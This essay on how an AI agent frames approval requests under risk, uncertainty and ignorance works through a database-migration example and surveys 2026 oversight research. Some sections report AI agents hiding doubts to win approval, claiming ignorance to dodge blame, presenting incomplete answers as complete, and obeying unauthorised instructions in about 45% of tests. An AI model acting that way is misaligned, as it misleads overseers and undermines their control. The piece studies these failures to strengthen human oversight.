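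This range includes the break-even probability, so the evidence doesn't settle the decision. The agent should give both ends, explain what each is based on and name a test that would narrow the range. If the range ran from 3% to 6%, one sentence would be enough: "Billing could break, but even the highest figure I can support is well under 10%."

Farber doubts that people who can't estimate a probability can reliably say how high or low it might be. American agencies have often stopped their ranges too early, and Farber's examples include officials who did not foresee that a tsunami could cause a nuclear meltdown. Economists' 90% ranges for growth missed a third of the time, which supports the same doubt. A range such as 3% to 9%, which stops just short of a 10% break-even probability, is therefore suspect. The agent could add what would have to be true for the probability to exceed 10%.

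The 10% also has to cover every way the move can fail, so the agent can't compare each danger with it separately. Suppose that failed copies and billing clashes are independent and that either costs $180,000. With a 2.5% chance of a failed copy, the move is worthwhile only if the chance of a clash is below about 7.7%. The expected result of the whole move then ranges from a gain of $9,150 to a loss of $33,750.

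A rehearsal on a copy of the system could make most of this unnecessary. Suppose it would show for certain whether the billing system breaks, so the company would go ahead only if the rehearsal went well. Ignoring failed copies, the rehearsal is worth the following amounts.

| Chance of a clash | Best average result without a rehearsal | Average result with one | Value of the rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|
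| 3% | $14,000 (approve) | $19,400 | $5,400 |
| 10% | $0 (approve or refuse) | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 25% | $0 (refuse) | $15,000 | $15,000 |

The rehearsal is worth at least $5,400 wherever the true chance lies in the range. If it costs $1,000 in staff time, the company should pay for it, and nobody has to settle on a probability or decide how much ambiguity bothers them. A rehearsal that misses some clashes is worth less, but its value could fall by four-fifths and still exceed the cost.

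Economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping an irreversible decision open has a value of its own when new information may arrive, as *Metis AI* (2026) explains. A calculation that treats today's choice as final omits this value and so favours committing too early. For an agent, this often means asking to run the test first instead of asking to make the move. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends something similar when an agent can't confirm a fact that its next step depends on. The agent should name the fact, run one limited check, and then either continue or hand the decision to a person.

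### Programs that nobody has listed

Programs that neither the agent nor the manager knows about may read the old database. The agent can say that such programs may exist, but it can't list them or describe what would happen if one failed. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) argues that current agents usually reduce ignorance to uncertainty about variables they already have, which leaves out whatever those variables don't cover. An agent would make this mistake if it raised the top of its billing range from 25% to 35% to allow for the unknown programs. The manager would then investigate the billing system instead of looking for other programs that read the database.

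The agent can't offer a probability here, but it can tell the manager where it searched, such as the company's code and a month of connection records. The manager may then remember that the accounts department opens a spreadsheet linked to the database once a year, at tax time. The agent can also point out what is new about the action. If nobody has ever moved this database, nobody has had a chance to discover what depends on it. Unknowns differ between actions, as Vierø's scanner and payroll examples showed, and the agent describes that difference in this part of the request.

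The manager also needs to know whether the company can undo the move, and until when. Here it can switch back until customers place orders on the new server, after which switching back would lose those orders. The agent should also explain how the company would notice a problem, because there may be no error message. A forgotten program that still reads the old server will keep running with out-of-date records. The agent could therefore leave the old server running and watch for anything that connects to it.

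A smaller first step limits the harm from effects that nobody has foreseen. The agent could move one customer's records, then wait and look for connections to the old server before asking to move the rest. The length of the wait determines what the company can learn. Waiting a day would reveal a program that runs every night but not the yearly spreadsheet. The agent should also promise to report surprises, as medical researchers must pass on new findings to their volunteers. The company could still act on such a report because most of the records would not have moved yet.

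Even for unlisted programs, the agent can calculate how likely an unforeseen problem would have to be to make the move a bad idea. Suppose the rehearsal goes well and brings the chance of a billing clash down to 3%. The known dangers, including failed copies, then have a combined chance of 5.4%, and the move gains $9,150 on average. If an unforeseen problem also cost $180,000, its chance would have to be above about 4.8%. If it cost $1.8 million, a chance of about 0.5% would be enough. Sunstein calls this "conditional justification", meaning that people who can't estimate a quantity can still identify the missing information and specify the conditions under which the decision would be right. The agent can't say whether the true chance is above 4.8%, but the manager can ask whether the search was thorough enough to make that unlikely. A Good-Turing estimate from a log of past incidents would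 give the manager a figure to compare with the 4.8%.

Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, proposes that organisations keep a register of such gaps. Each entry records something untested, unverified or outside the evidence, and links it to an action and a person responsible. "We have not asked the accounts department about its spreadsheets" is a good entry, because somebody can ask them. Dykstra accepts that the register will be incomplete and will turn only some unknown dangers into known ones.

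### The finished request

The agent could put all this to the manager in under 150 words:

> May I rehearse moving the customer database on a copy tomorrow, then move one customer's records? I'll ask again before moving the rest. A full move gains $20,000 if it works and loses $180,000 if it fails, so it's worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 10%. Copying failed in 6 of 240 similar moves (2.5%), but our database is 12 years old and the log doesn't record the age of the others, so that rate may not apply to ours. I put the chance of the billing system breaking between 3% and 25%, depending on how it finds the server, which the rehearsal should show. Other programs may also read the old database, which nobody has moved before. I searched our code and last month's connections, but I could have missed something like a spreadsheet that connects once a year. Do you know of any other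 programs that use it? We can switch back until new orders arrive. I'll watch the old server for programs still using it and report anything unexpected.

The agent first planned to move the whole database but ends up asking for a rehearsal instead. The calculation supports a rehearsal anywhere in the range, while the full move could lose money on average, so the agent has no good reason to request the full move yet. By asking about other programs, the agent also gives the manager a chance to add information, not just approve or refuse.

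The harness should add information that the agent can't provide in its own words. The approval screen that Hossain and colleagues designed shows the user's original instruction word for word and the exact action, taken from a monitor's record rather than the agent's description. The reviewer can open the events behind each statement. Similarly, "6 of 240" should link to the log. Their screen also shows no verdict on whether the action is allowed, so people have to judge the consequence themselves.

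### Warnings that fit every action

Critics can fairly object, as they do with medical consent forms, that a manager learns nothing about a particular move from "there may be unforeseen effects". A warning such as "I searched last month's connections, but could have missed a yearly spreadsheet" avoids this problem because it is specific to the move, and would make no sense in a request to rename a file. As a simple test, a company could check whether the agent would have written the same warning for a different action, and delete it if so.

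Hossain and colleagues found that general warnings work badly in software too. Their monitor normally compares each action with the user's instructions. When they removed that comparison, the share of harmful multi-step workflows it caught fell from 86% to 37.5%, and false alarms on harmless actions rose from about 4% to 12.5%.

*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) scores how well AI systems describe what they could not access. In one of its 72 tasks, a system advises on whether to buy a company. The documents it can open support a cautious yes, but a memo it isn't allowed to open reveals an uninsured liability that should stop the purchase. A vague hedge earns little credit. For full marks, the system has to name the missing document, the restricted area that holds it and the conclusions it could change.

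In early runs on the company-purchase tasks, Claude Opus never presented an incomplete answer as complete, GPT-4o did so about 5% of the time, and Claude Haiku often did. For describing the gaps, Claude Opus scored only 0.74 out of 1 and GPT-4o 0.65. These models are now old. The test is also easier than the manager's problem, because in the worked example the system can read in one of the visible documents that restricted files exist and only has to pass that on, while a month of connection records contains no trace of the programs that didn't connect.

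### Requests that nobody reads

A longer request is useless if approval fatigue leads people to click "yes" without reading it, but short prompts don't prevent this. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of agents misusing files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched approval off, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effects; some reports involved both. Zhong and colleagues conclude that prompts that are both frequent and uninformative push people to allow everything.

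The model request takes a little over half a minute to read. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took about five seconds less when the screen joined the facts into a statement of the consequence than when it listed them chronologically. Participants answered 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly with the joined version, 76.7% with the list and 57.1% with a conventional short prompt. Organising the facts well can therefore save time, although the small differences may be noise. Joining the facts didn't help when a violation depended on a link running through several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either version, perhaps because one sentence compressed too much.

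Half a minute is a reasonable time to spend reviewing a request to approve a $180,000 decision, but too long for a spelling correction. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists seven questions that a company should be able to answer about any consequential action, such as who permitted it, what evidence connects the request to the effect and who may challenge it. It warns against turning these into seven prompts for every action, since an agent that only reads files may need no human checkpoint.

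The order of the request also matters, because some people will read only the first line before clicking "yes". With the model request, they would approve a rehearsal and the move of one customer's records. If the agent had opened with "May I move the customer database?" and put the smaller step at the end, they would have approved the whole move.

### Pleading ignorance and hiding it

An agent that is allowed to report ignorance can misuse that option by hiding a doubt to win approval, or by calling everything unknown so that nobody can blame it or the company that built it when something goes wrong.

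Current training probably favours agents that hide their doubts. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use the term "compliance bias" for the incentives that lead agents to proceed without good grounds. One widely used test compares the final state of a database with the correct one, so an agent that guesses a record number correctly gets the same score as one that looks it up. Some tests of web agents give zero both to an agent that stops and asks and to one that leaks the user's credit card details. If developers optimise for scores like these, an agent that leaves out its doubts will often look better than one that reports them.

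The proposed remedy is a separate program that blocks an action until a specific condition holds, regardless of the model's output. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, it stopped 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions but let through only 75% to 92% of authorised work.

An unfounded claim of ignorance is easier to catch if the agent has to say what it searched. "The effect on other programs is unknown" gives a reviewer nothing to check, whereas "I searched last month's connections" can be compared with the harness's record of which files the agent opened. Dykstra adds that the agent should not control the evidence for its own claims, because it would then be vouching for itself. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a legal standard that would give companies a reason to keep such records. An agent would have to describe any high-risk act and get confirmation first, and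 a court could hold missing, selective or self-serving logs against whoever controlled the logging.

Disclosure can also move blame onto the manager. Dykstra calls the person who approves an action a "liability sink" when they carry the responsibility but are in no position to understand or challenge it. A request that lists ten unknowns above a single "Approve" button would put the manager in that position. The agent can avoid this by giving the manager something to do about each unknown, such as ordering a rehearsal, starting with one customer or asking the accounts department.

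### Cases between the three states

Risk, Knightian uncertainty and ignorance have no sharp boundaries between them. Sunstein describes lack of knowledge as a continuum, since even a single confident figure rests on judgements about probability. Knight had conceded much the same about figures that come from counting, such as the 2.5% for failed copies.

Writers also define these terms differently. Benk and Sokol call a situation ambiguous when its probabilities are unknown but could in principle be discovered, and uncertain when the outcomes themselves are neither known nor knowable. By that definition, the unlisted programs might count as ambiguity, because a complete audit of the company's computers would find them.

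The agent can write a good request without classifying each danger correctly. It could report the risk of failed copies as 2.5% or as a range of 1% to 5%, and the manager would make the same decision. The choice matters only if the range includes the break-even probability, and then the agent should give the range.

The boundary between Knightian uncertainty and ignorance matters more, because the remedies differ. A rehearsal of the billing system will reveal a billing clash but may reveal nothing about a spreadsheet in the accounts department. Searching further, asking people and taking a smaller first step help more with effects that nobody has listed. An agent that can't tell which it faces can recommend both kinds of remedy, as the model request does.

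### Matching the evidence to the severity of the action

Several proposals from 2026 would set in advance how much evidence or approval an action needs, based on the harm it could do. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) states the basic rule that the confidence required before an agent acts alone must never fall as severity rises. In the paper's example, a company lets an agent rebook a trip without approval when the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. The agent may hold a fare while it waits for an answer, but must not buy an international ticket without approval.

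The break-even test gives one such threshold. The database move needs at least a 90% chance of success, or about 98.9% if the loss were $1.8 million. In Armesto and Kolb's framework, which they have not tested, confidence instead concerns whether the agent has understood the task, used permitted evidence and methods, and has the authority to act. An agent could be certain of all of that and still break the billing system.

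Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, derive a much stricter threshold for voice assistants, which sometimes mishear a command or obey the television. Let q be the chance that the assistant has understood correctly, G the gain from a correct action, C the cost of a wrong one and κ the cost of asking. Acting is worth qG − (1 − q)C on average, and asking is worth G − κ. Acting is therefore at least as good only if

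q ≥ 1 − κ / (G + C).

With the sums from the database move and $20 for the manager's time, the agent should act without asking only if it is at least 99.99% sure. This is far above 90% because the formula compares acting with asking, while the break-even test compares approving with refusing. The formula also assumes that the manager's answer removes all doubt. That is reasonable for "Did you say fifteen or fifty?", but the manager can't answer "Will the billing system break?" In tests on recordings, adding an explicit decision step cut the share of overheard remarks that the assistant acted on from 41% to between 7% and 10%, while the assistant still served 83% to 85% of valid requests.

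*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the estimated chance of failure by the size of the harm. The program then runs the action, checks it, tries it in an isolated copy or asks a person, whichever has the lowest total of remaining harm and cost. It uses the isolated copy only for reversible actions, and in the simulation it sends only irreversible ones to a person. With the same computing budget, serious errors occurred in 7.02% of simulated runs, compared with 14.75% when the program ranked actions by uncertainty alone. When checking was its only option and it ignored reversibility, the figure was 15.53%. A simpler rule that ranked actions by chance of failure times harm had a slightly lower error rate, 5.82%, but sent 12.6% of actions to a person instead of 8.7%.

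These results depend on numbers that Zhang and colleagues assumed. The most doubtful is the 96% of failures that human approval is supposed to remove. In both Hossain and colleagues' experiment and Anthropic's, people caught a far smaller share of bad requests. If approval works that badly, rules that send many actions to people lose much of their advantage. The method also needs a single probability of failure for each action. For the billing clash, it would have to use the midpoint or one end of the range, and that choice could determine whether the manager hears about the move at all.

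*VeriWeave Govern* (2026) doesn't need a probability. A company writes rules that list the types of evidence each action requires. If evidence is missing or no rule covers an action, the system sends the action to a person. A rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that allows it. Sending unfamiliar actions to a person is a sensible default, but the system doesn't help with unforeseen effects of familiar ones. "Move a database" could match a rule and have all the required evidence even though nobody has listed the yearly spreadsheet as something the move could affect.

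Other proposals sort actions by how hard they are to undo. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has twelve classes of action, from reading records to creating further agents. It rates drafting an email as fully reversible and contacting a customer as hard to reverse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses five properties: consequence, reversibility, urgency, how easily someone can verify the result, and exposure to attackers. It ranks reversibility as the most important because reversibility "converts an error into a cost". It also predicts that when there are many requests, people who audit a sample of reversible, limited actions will catch more errors than people who approve every one, though nobody has tested this yet.

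*Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that people should form their own view before they see the machine's recommendation, a condition few products meet. The model request doesn't meet it either, because it opens with the agent's plan. An agent could give the facts first and its plan second, but someone who read only the first line would then not know what they were approving. For a very large decision, the company could have a second person read the facts without the plan.

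The agent should not set the scale itself, whichever one a company uses. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models with instructions from people who had no authority to give them. The agents obeyed in 45.9% of runs when the change was reversible and in 44.8% when it moved money or credentials, so they were hardly more careful when more was at stake. Dykstra also wants accountable people to decide beforehand which actions need review, and says an agent's authority should narrow as its evidence weakens.

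A fixed class can still be wrong for a particular action. Deleting a storage volume is trivial on an unused test server, but it was disastrous at PocketOS. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by adjusting each tool's basic severity for the number of records, the amount of money and the cost of reversing the action. Combinations of actions can also need their own rules. Armesto and Kolb point out that a company may let someone draft payments and approve payments, but forbid them to do both for the same payment.

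A result in decision theory supports granting permission class by class. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a person should let an AI agent decide on their behalf. If the two share values, the person should be willing to hand over every decision only if they trust the agent totally. Total trust means that whenever the person learns that the agent expects a result of at least some amount, they expect at least that amount too. If the values may differ, handing over every decision also requires the values to be almost perfectly aligned. Handing over a limited class of decisions requires much less, and can make sense even when the agent's values are somewhat off. The manager could reasonably let the agent rename files and restart test servers without asking, while requiring a full request for the customer database. A manager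 who approves every request without reading it has in practice handed over every decision, which only total trust would justify.
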